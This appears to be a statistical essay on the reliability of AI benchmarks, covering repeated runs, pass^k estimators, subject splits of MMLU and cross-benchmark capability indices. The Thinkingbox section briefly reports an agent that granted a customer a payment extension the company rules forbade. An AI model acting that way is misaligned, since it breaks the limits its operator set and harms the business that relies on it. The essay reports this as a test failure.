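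None of this affects the finding that the leading models sometimes fail questions most people get right, because a few clear cases are enough to show it, however the researchers found them. The test also works well for comparing one model under different conditions, such as more and less reasoning, because the questions stay the same. And a company that wants to find a model's likely embarrassing failures may prefer a test made of likely failures to a fair sample of easy questions, most of which the model would answer correctly. To estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, the company would need a random sample of its users' questions.

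### SimpleBench and its human baseline

SimpleBench, an earlier test of everyday reasoning, has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its makers presented it as a test on which people with a high-school education beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, according to an older version of SimpleBench's site. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4%, still below the human average.

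In June 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded a new top score of 81.9% for Claude Fable, up from 79.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark's makers have since crossed out the statement that people outperform every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's subtitle. The highest scores on the website Tabbit are 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

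The human average is too imprecise to show when models overtook people. Nine participants each answered 25 random questions, 225 in total. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 89%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because some people are better at such questions than others and only nine took part. The 42-point gap between people and o1-preview was clearly real. But Claude Fable's 81.9% and Claude Fable 5.1's 86.6% both lie within the interval, so the makers had little evidence that people were still ahead of Claude Fable, and there is little evidence now that people are behind Claude Fable 5.1.

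SimpleBench reports the average of five runs, which hides the inconsistency that Humanity's First Exam measures. SimpleBench could reveal it by also reporting the share of questions that each model gets right in all five runs.

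## Thinkingbox, business tasks run twenty times

Humanity's First Exam repeats short questions with one-line answers. Thinkingbox, a benchmark from researchers at Microsoft and four universities, instead runs AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks with many steps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on it, with 10,140 runs per model.

The agent works on the support desk of one of five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. It chats with a customer or employee, played by another language model, and uses software tools to look up or change company records. Every run of a task opens with the same message. After that, the simulated user gives facts only when the agent asks for them, and its wording varies from run to run.

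In one insurance task, a customer who is seven days late with a $210 payment asks for an extension. The rules allow two extensions in 12 months and she has already had two, so the agent should refuse. One agent checked how many she had had, granted a third anyway and told her that her account now showed three.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's databases with the one correct final state. The agent can take any route to that state, but it fails if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final message, for example for whether the agent revealed a confidential detail. In the other 477 tasks, an agent that updates the records correctly and then misinforms the customer still passes.

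### Failures that repeat and failures that move

The table shows the six models with the highest pass@1. The last two columns count the tasks each model never passed in 20 runs and the tasks it passed every time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Never passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 45 | 128 |
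| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 86.79% | 67 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 88.56% | 58 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 31 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20, the estimated share of tasks it would solve 20 times in a row. It fails mostly on the same tasks each time, and the 147 tasks it never passed account for 70% of its failed runs. If every run of every task had an independent 58.31% chance of success, its pass^20 would be only about 0.002%, and it would almost certainly solve every task at least once.

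Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has almost the same pass@1 as Astra, but it fails on different tasks from run to run. It solved all but 31 tasks at least once, and those 31 account for only 14% of its failed runs. It must therefore have solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved, so most of Astra's repeated failures don't come from broken tasks.

We can work out how well one run predicts the next from the standard errors Li and colleagues report. With 507 tasks and a pass rate near 58%, a single run has a standard error of about 2.2 points for either model. Averaging 20 runs removes most of the prediction noise and lowers the standard error to 2.03 points for Astra and 1.55 for Kimi K3. This implies that differences between tasks account for about 85% of the variance in Astra's single-run results and 47% in Kimi K3's.

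| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing a task again after one failure | 91% | 70% |
| Chance of failing a task after one pass | 6% | 23% |

A list of the tasks that Astra failed in one run therefore describes its weaknesses well, and a company could give those tasks to someone else. The same list for Kimi K3 would include many tasks that it can do and miss many that it will fail next time. The list would still be somewhat useful, because 70% is well above Kimi K3's overall failure rate of 43%, but a company would need to run each task many times to learn much about whether Kimi K3 can do it.

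Kimi K3's high pass@20 is also less useful here than it would be in mathematics, where one can try again after a wrong answer. An agent that fails a business task may already have refunded the wrong order, and the failure can be hard to notice. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had used a tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally.

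Some of the variation may come from the test rather than the agents. An audit covered 15 models, but not Astra or Kimi K3. Two language models judged that 6.3% of the simulated user's replies contained invented or contradictory facts, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Technical errors, which count as failures, affected 0.7% of the audited conversations. If these errors occurred at random, that rate would lower a perfect agent's pass^20 to 87%.

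### The plug-in estimate of pass^20

Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks every time, which is 45.6%, but the table gives its pass^20 as 46.89%. The difference comes from the plug-in estimator that Li and colleagues use. It treats the observed pass rate on each task as the true chance of success, raises it to the 20th power and averages the results over all tasks:

pass^20 = average of (passes / 20)^20.

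A task that a model passes in all 20 runs counts as 1. A task it passes in 19 runs counts as 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and one it passes in 10 runs counts as 0.5^20, or about a millionth.

The usual unbiased estimator, which DeepMind seems to have used for Humanity's First Exam, would score a task 1 if the model passed all 20 runs and 0 otherwise, because 20 runs contain only one set of 20. Li and colleagues rejected this estimator because it can't distinguish between models on difficult tasks they rarely pass. But their own estimator barely distinguishes between them either, since a task passed in five of 20 runs scores about a trillionth. In practice, their estimator gives partial credit for tasks the model almost always passes.

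That credit makes the estimate too high on average. If a model has a 95% chance of passing a task, the true value is 0.36, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.52. The effect is larger for models whose results vary more. It adds 1.3 points to Astra's score and 4.2 to Kimi K3's, so the true gap between them is probably wider than the gap in the table.

### When the total stays the same

Few developers run a benchmark 20 times, and many run it only once or twice. Similar totals from two runs can hide changes in individual tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small pieces of web pages, such as sliders and date pickers, and ran 278 of the tasks twice. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

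The exact tie was partly luck. If each of the 48 changes were equally likely to go either way, the total would typically shift by about seven tasks, or 2.5 points. Guan and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and interface twice. No total changed by more than 1.4 points between runs, but between 2.5% and 17.3% of tasks in each combination changed outcome.

The share of tasks whose outcome changes between runs also indicates how random the failures are. A model like model B from the first section, with the same 52.5% chance of success on every task, would get a different outcome on half of the tasks in a second run. GPT-5 mini's outcome changed on about a third as many, so most of its failures repeat. The developer needs only two runs to see this, if they keep the result for each task.

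In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found that results varied more on longer professional tasks. They ran each of five models five times on 50 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, which gives a pass, partial credit or a fail. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of tasks changed band between runs. The average score changed little because these changes cancelled out. Where a task's results varied, a pass on the original run tended to be followed by lower scores and a fail by higher ones, as one would expect if luck had contributed to the original result.

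Measures of inconsistency are also uncertain. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, and it changed bands on 25.3% of them. When they ran 50 of those tasks again with the same settings, it changed bands on 46.0%. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so something about the conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs.

Total scores aren't always steady either. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study in which a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, varied by up to 6 points depending on the run.

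### The same model on audit work

Astra's consistency varied by benchmark. It was steady on Thinkingbox and on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, where Li and colleagues found that it solved 94.8% on an average attempt and 94.5% on all five attempts. It was much less consistent in *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), where agents fill in audit spreadsheets for invented companies. A spreadsheet passes only if it meets every criterion, of which there are about ten on average. Huang and colleagues ran 11 models eight times on each of 45 tasks. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

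| Model | One run | Two of two | Four of four | Eight of eight | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 44 | 87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 29 | 18 | 13 | 76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 58 |

Over eight runs, Astra sometimes passed and sometimes failed 28 of the 45 audit tasks (62%). On Thinkingbox it did so on only 25% of tasks, even though 20 runs gave it more chances to vary. After one failure on an audit task, it would fail the same task again about 74% of the time, compared with 91% on Thinkingbox. The strict scoring of the audit tasks may explain part of the difference. Astra met 91% of the criteria on average, so one borderline entry could often decide whether the whole spreadsheet passed. A user can't assume that a model will be as consistent on one kind of work as on another.

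GLM-5.2 passed seven tasks every time, while Kimi K3 had no task it passed every time. Their scores look similar if you only measure how often they pass a single run and how often they pass at least once in eight runs. After two runs, the difference in consistency was only 4 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise on 45 tasks.

### More tasks or more runs

Running one audit task once with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $3.30, so running all 45 eight times costs about $1,200. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating the same tasks and adding new ones.

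Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show how the two compare. If a benchmark has N tasks and a model runs each one R times, the variance of its score is

(between + within / R) / N.

Here "between" is the variance of the model's success rates across tasks, and "within" is the average of p(1 − p), where p is its success rate on a task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. Even unlimited runs per task can't reduce the variance by more than a factor of 1 + within / between.

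Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed or failed 79.7% of the problems on all five runs, so there was little random variation for repeated runs to average out. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by no more than 23% for any model. The same formula gives limits of about 8% for Astra and 31% for Kimi K3 on Thinkingbox, so the 23% maximum does not apply to every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues also used a setting that makes models' answers less random than in many other studies.

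If Li and colleagues had spent their 10,140 runs on 10,140 different tasks, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points for both models, instead of 2.03 and 1.55. But someone would have had to write the tasks. When a new task costs much more than a run, repetition becomes worthwhile, and the most precise score comes from about

R = √((within / between) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

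runs of each task. For the audit benchmark, auditors contributed about 1,100 hours to 90 tasks, or 12 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, a task costs about $1,200, while one run of it on all 11 models costs about $21. For Claude Opus 5.5, "within" is about 0.09 (pass@1 minus pass^2) and "between" about 0.12. The formula then gives six or seven runs, close to the eight that Huang and colleagues chose.

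The formula requires repeated runs, because one result per task doesn't show whether a second would be the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs of each task, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. They also warn against treating repeated runs as independent items, which is like counting 50 variants of an arithmetic problem as 50 problems. On their benchmark, that mistake made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

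Repeating only some tasks can be enough. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a case where 880 programming tasks should each be run five times, but only 1,100 of the 4,400 planned runs can be done. They run every task once and a random 220 a second time. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the skipped runs would probably have agreed too, which justifies a narrower interval. On recorded results, this method gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

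The number of tasks needed to compare agents adequately also depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, but that 90% were needed on SWE-bench Verified.

All these calculations are for estimating the average score precisely. A company that wants to hand one job to an agent needs repeated runs of that job, even if they add little to the precision of the overall score. If the agent passes 20 times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5%, the agent would have to pass 59 times in a row.

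*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes choosing each run based on earlier results and how much harm a failure would do, to find as many serious failures as possible on a given budget. A company could use this method to decide which jobs not to give an agent. But the company couldn't calculate the agent's ordinary failure rate directly from those runs, because the method repeats the tasks where failures seem most likely or most harmful.

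## MMLU, what an average over many subjects measures

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) averages over 57 subjects, from college biology to business ethics, unlike Thinkingbox, whose tasks are all of one general kind. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and many people treat the share a model gets right as a measure of its general ability.

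MMLU no longer separates the best models. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on about 1,500 of its questions, and four of them scored between 88.7% and 92.5%. With that many questions, a score of 91% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the results can't show whether Grok 4.20 (91.1%) is better than DeepSeek-V3.2 (90.9%). Scores also have little room to rise, because an earlier review found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's answer labels, and a model that answered every question correctly might score only 93.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the same four models also scored close together, between 82.2% and 86.2%.

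### What the total mostly follows

MMLU still separates weaker models, and Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used 1,000 open-weight ones to examine what the total reflects. They took every model's answer to every question, about 14 million in all, and estimated the difficulty of each question with item response theory. Then they divided the questions as MMLU's designers had done, into 3,153 from 19 STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and 10,889 from 38 other subjects. The total is therefore

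0.2245 × STEM accuracy + 0.7755 × non-STEM accuracy.

A model that scores 90% in STEM and 80% elsewhere gets 82.2% overall. A model that scores 78% in STEM and 85% elsewhere gets 83.4%, so it ranks higher despite scoring 12 points lower in STEM.

Suppose a company wants a model for scientific work and considers the 50 with the highest total scores. Of these, 46 are also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 39 are in the top 50 on the STEM questions. The company would therefore miss 11 of the 50 models (22%) with the highest STEM scores.

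Much of this would happen with any smaller set of questions. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets as large as the STEM set, the total displaced 14.4% of the top 50. When they drew whole subjects at random, it displaced 22.4%, about as many as for STEM. The total is therefore about as rough a guide to a random selection of subjects as it is to STEM, so the company's loss, though real, doesn't show that STEM is a special case. Some of the displaced models also missed the top 50 by very little. Seven pairs of duplicate models had totals within 0.1 points of each other, yet one pair was 23 places apart in the STEM ranking.

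Paquin and Jain conclude, on weak evidence, that MMLU primarily tests the recall of facts, not reasoning. They measured nine features of each question's wording, such as how many steps of logic it seemed to involve, and together these explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Only one feature clearly affected STEM and non-STEM questions differently. A higher density of names made STEM questions harder but made no difference to the rest. The split between STEM and non-STEM is also a poor stand-in for reasoning and recall, since formal logic counts as non-STEM and college biology as STEM.

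The models' estimated abilities in the two halves correlate at 0.965, which suggests that the halves measure almost the same thing. But the correlation depends on which models were tested. These ranged from 3 million to over 180 billion parameters, and across such a range the largest models are better at nearly everything. Differences between subjects would matter more to a company choosing between models of similar strength.

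The audit also shows how easily item-level data can mislead. After Paquin and Jain allowed for guessing, they found only a small tendency for stronger models to lose more accuracy on questions that required longer chains of reasoning. The correlation was −0.77 before that adjustment, largely because a weak model gets about a quarter of all questions right by guessing and so has little accuracy to lose on the harder ones. When they simulated models that had no special difficulty with long chains, guessing alone produced a correlation of −0.90.

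### Splitting the score by subject

The obvious remedy is to report the STEM score separately, which loses little precision. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for the 3,153 STEM questions and 0.3 for the whole test.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) applies the same idea to many benchmarks. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in 10 languages. A language model labels each question by subject, by the skill it needs and by whether it concerns a particular culture. In a check, the model assigned the right subject to 87% of the questions. The labels often differ from what a benchmark's name suggests. For example, ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, includes questions about old basketball teams. Of the English questions, 65% fall outside the subjects their benchmark's makers advertised.

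The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, which gives 105 pairs. In 31 of these pairs (29.5%), the model that did better on science did worse on arts and sports. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.41, somewhat below the average of 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues found between whole benchmarks before equal training. Some of the swaps must involve nearly tied models, whose order means little.

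Models with nearly the same total score can still differ by subject. Among pairs with totals no more than 5 points apart, the median difference in total was 1.2 points, but the median pair differed by 4.7 points in an average subject. Chance explains only a little of this. The English test had about 33,000 questions in six broad subjects, so random error in the difference between two models would typically be about one point per subject.

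The mix of subjects also affects the total score. The researchers assembled 1,000-question tests from the same collection in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of existing benchmarks. The average model's English score varied by 3.4 points depending on the mix, so it is risky to compare scores on two benchmarks just because their names are similar. More than half of the English MMLU covers the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of KMMLU, its Korean counterpart, is STEM. A model that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may be weaker in either Korean or science.

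### One number for unevenness

A full list of subject scores is hard to compare across dozens of benchmarks. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose summarising it in a second number, HARMONY, to report beside the average. They group questions on which a model makes similar predictions into subdomains and measure the model's accuracy in each. Every subdomain then gets a closeness score,

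closeness = exp(−((accuracy − average) / b)²),

which is 1 if its accuracy equals the model's average and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The number b sets how fast it falls. It is about 1.5 times the typical distance of the subdomains from their median, and never less than 2 percentage points. Multiplying a subdomain's closeness by its share of the questions gives its weight, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the weights of the k subdomains are p₁ to p_k,

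HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k.

This is the entropy of the weights, divided by its largest possible value. It is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly all the weight.

The researchers interpret a high value as a sign that the average represents the subdomains well. Three invented biology tests, each with three subdomains, show that this interpretation can be wrong.

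| Share of questions | Accuracy | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 66%, 70%, 74% | 0.98 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.98 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.36 |

The first two tests get the same value because b grows with the spread of the accuracies, which cancels out the difference between a spread of 8 points and a spread of 40. The third gets a low value because one subdomain has most of the questions, even though the average matches the accuracy in every subdomain. HARMONY can still help identify a lopsided benchmark, but a reader needs the subdomain scores to know whether the average is misleading.

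Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. It varied widely, and benchmarks with lower average HARMONY also tended to vary more from model to model (correlation of −0.79). They then removed questions that resembled many others, to make the benchmarks more even. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They take this as evidence that low-HARMONY benchmarks give fragile averages. But part of the contrast comes from the procedure, which removes as little as 5% of the questions from the most harmonious benchmarks and up to half from the least harmonious.

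### Nine questions on contract law

Finer splits soon leave too few questions in each group. Chen and colleagues designed TIDE to find the groups of questions that best reveal the strengths and weaknesses of particular models. A language model reads the questions, without seeing any results, and proposes several ways to divide them. A program then picks the division that makes each model's results most alike within a group and best separates the models from each other. The process repeats on each new group until no division helps enough, which produces a tree.

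On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 85.2%. TIDE found much larger differences on individual topics within the benchmark. Claude scored 100% on reasoning about markets in microeconomics, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% on contract law, compared with 77.8% for Claude.

Chen and colleagues print these percentages without the number of questions behind them. The smallest group that fits the contract law scores would have nine questions, with Claude getting seven right and GPT-5.4 eight. Any multiple of nine also fits, and the paper sets a minimum of 100 questions per group, but that minimum can't have applied to every tree. The tree for puzzles from the BBH benchmark, which the paper prints in full, ends in 31 groups. These would need at least 3,100 questions, but the researchers built each tree from 1,500. Other results also look like fractions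 of small numbers. On anatomy, for example, 61.9% and 81.0% match 13 and 17 out of 21.

The size of the group determines whether the difference in contract law is meaningful. The table gives a rough 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 11.1-point lead, assuming the two models' answers are independent.

| Questions in the group | Claude right | GPT-5.4 right | Interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
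| 9 | 7 | 8 | −23 to 45 |
| 27 | 21 | 24 | −9 to 31 |
| 108 | 84 | 96 | 1 to 21 |

With nine questions, the lead comes down to one answer, and Claude's true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

Even the last row is too favourable, because TIDE searches for groups where the models differ. If two models each had a true accuracy of 86% in each of 15 groups of 100 questions and made their errors independently, the largest measured gap between them would still be about 10 points on average. Chen and colleagues present it as a strength that their method turns a 1-point difference in the total into a 19-point difference in a single group. Small groups and a search for the largest gap would produce some of that increase even between equally accurate models.

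As a partial guard against chance, they built each tree from half of the questions and used the other half to check whether a model's weak groups stayed in the same order of weakness. On MMLU-Pro the rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94. This is good evidence that the trees find questions that are hard for a given model, but it doesn't test a particular gap between two models. Some weaknesses were also slight. On the new MMLU-Pro questions, Claude's weak groups were only 1.6 points below its average, compared with 19.7 points on BBH.

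A large gap on a small group of questions is best treated as a reason to write more of them. On DROP, a reading test, GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower than its predecessor GPT-5.2 at calculating with large numbers, although their totals differed by only 0.7. Seven answers out of 17 would produce that gap. The gap could reflect a serious fault in the newer model, and a test with a few hundred such calculations would settle the matter with little effort. A law firm would need about 170 contract law questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points.

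### Whether tests of the same concept agree

The firm could collect those questions from several benchmarks, but only if questions with the same label measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They assigned each benchmark a concept based on what its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or sensitive to answer format, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

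Tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and tests of different concepts should agree less. The capability benchmarks met the first condition but, except for summarisation, failed the second, since a reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test as closely as with another reasoning test. This result matches the high correlation between the halves of MMLU and has a similar weakness. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so that effect could hide smaller differences between the concepts.

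Many safety benchmarks failed the first condition. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests of the same concept were often close to zero or negative. One explanation is that the tests are bad. Another is that "bias" covers several things that don't necessarily occur together, so an average would mean little even if each test were sound.

A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. In a regression on both, its effect was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. The effect of format was strongest when the researchers sorted benchmarks into just two groups, those that use a language model as judge and all the others. Concept then had no detectable effect.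 Benchmarks that use language models as judges may share the judges' errors.

Some benchmarks seem to have the wrong label. BBQ tests for social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, so better reasoning alone could raise a model's BBQ accuracy. That accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

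### Results for every question

All these analyses needed a record of which model got which question right. Developers produce this record whenever they run a benchmark, but usually publish only the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish the full record in a common format, wherever law and ethics allow. Each entry would contain the original question, the prompt the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

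Such records can reveal faulty questions. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, put MMLU questions to six models, 20 times each, and flagged those where stronger models did worse than weaker ones more often than chance would likely explain. They repeated this with three sets of models and flagged 27% to 32% of the questions. A wrong answer key could cause this pattern, because a weak model that guesses will sometimes pick the option wrongly marked as correct, while a strong model will reliably avoid it. But the share flagged is four or five times the estimated rate of label errors, so most of the flagged questions are probably sound. A benchmark's maintainers can use the flags to decide which questions to review first.

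The main objection to publishing is that questions could end up in training data. That matters little for MMLU, which has been public for years, but it is why DeepMind keeps most of Humanity's First Exam private. A developer that keeps its questions private could still publish which answers were right and wrong, listed by question number. Readers could then compare two models question by question and calculate how uncertain the difference is, but they couldn't regroup the questions by content.

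With the questions included, the law firm could pick out the contract law questions from many benchmarks and compare its two candidate models on far more than nine. Both models would still need to have answered the same questions. In OpenEval, the number of models with results on a given dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

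## The Epoch Capabilities Index, one number from dozens of benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale. Many pairs of models have no benchmark in common, so nobody can compare them question by question. Running one benchmark on every model wouldn't solve this because, as Epoch points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on an easy one.

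The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They use the same kind of curve as item response theory but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. As before, the curve passes 50% where capability equals difficulty. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all similarly hard.

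Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the curve closest to all the scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 5, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

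### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model, released between them, has taken both. For simplicity, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
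| Old | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. For other scores, we can turn the formula round:

capability − difficulty = log(score / (1 − score)) / slope.

The middle model's 88% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark puts it 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula then predicts the two missing scores.

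The answer depends on the slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's capability only 3. The middle model's score doesn't determine the slope, because it gives only one point on the hard benchmark's curve. A second model tested on both benchmarks would add another point, so the method works better when more models have been tested on both.

The link is also weak when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If the middle model had scored 98% on the easy benchmark, its capability would be 3.9, and one more percentage point would raise it to 4.6. Near 50%, one more point would add only 0.04. Ho and colleagues think this has led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models score well on them yet.

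### What the index predicts

Ho and colleagues tested the method by hiding a tenth of the scores, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. They repeated this for each tenth. The predictions explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Much of that 86% comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. Someone who knew nothing about the models could do fairly well by guessing low scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and high ones on WinoGrande. Within single benchmarks that had more than 25 scores, the method explained 71% of the variance on average, and that figure seems to include scores used in the fit. A model's capability is a good rough guide to its score on another benchmark, but an error of 10 points is larger than most gaps between leading models.

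They also tested whether the pooled capability score could predict a measure from outside the 38 benchmarks. This was the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line between the pooled score and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models and tested it on the others. The pooled score explained 85% of the variance. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond explained 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, more than the pooled score, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

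This supports pooling, but less strongly than you might think from the 85%, because capabilities and time horizons both rise with release date, and any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated. The test doesn't show that the index can identify the better of two models released in the same month.

AI companies might also have inflated the index by training their models for particular benchmarks. To check this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once from recent benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements and once from recent benchmarks they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is compatible with no inflation or a modest amount.

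### How many abilities the scores reveal

The formula gives each model a single capability score, and some benchmark results don't fit it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed nearly the same data in 2025 and found that two components explained most of the variance. The first corresponds roughly to the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

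Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. They disagree about how many factors there are. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), Ilić and Gignac found one general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, Burnell and colleagues found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

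Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks, or 79% of the total, and the second for as much as 0.91. One common rule keeps a component if it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. Another, parallel analysis, keeps it if it accounts for more than random numbers usually would, which was 1.57 benchmarks' worth for the second component. Both rules kept only the first component.

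But these rules can easily miss a second factor when the first is so large. The other eleven components together account for only 2.47 benchmarks' worth of variance, an average of 0.22 each, and the second accounts for about four times that average. Adding more models alone wouldn't have changed the result, because the threshold from random numbers never falls below 1.

Zhu tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, measure something that the other eight do not. The four formed no separate factor under the rule chosen in advance. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%, which cut the squared error by about a sixth. The improvement was statistically significant for three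 of the four benchmarks. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

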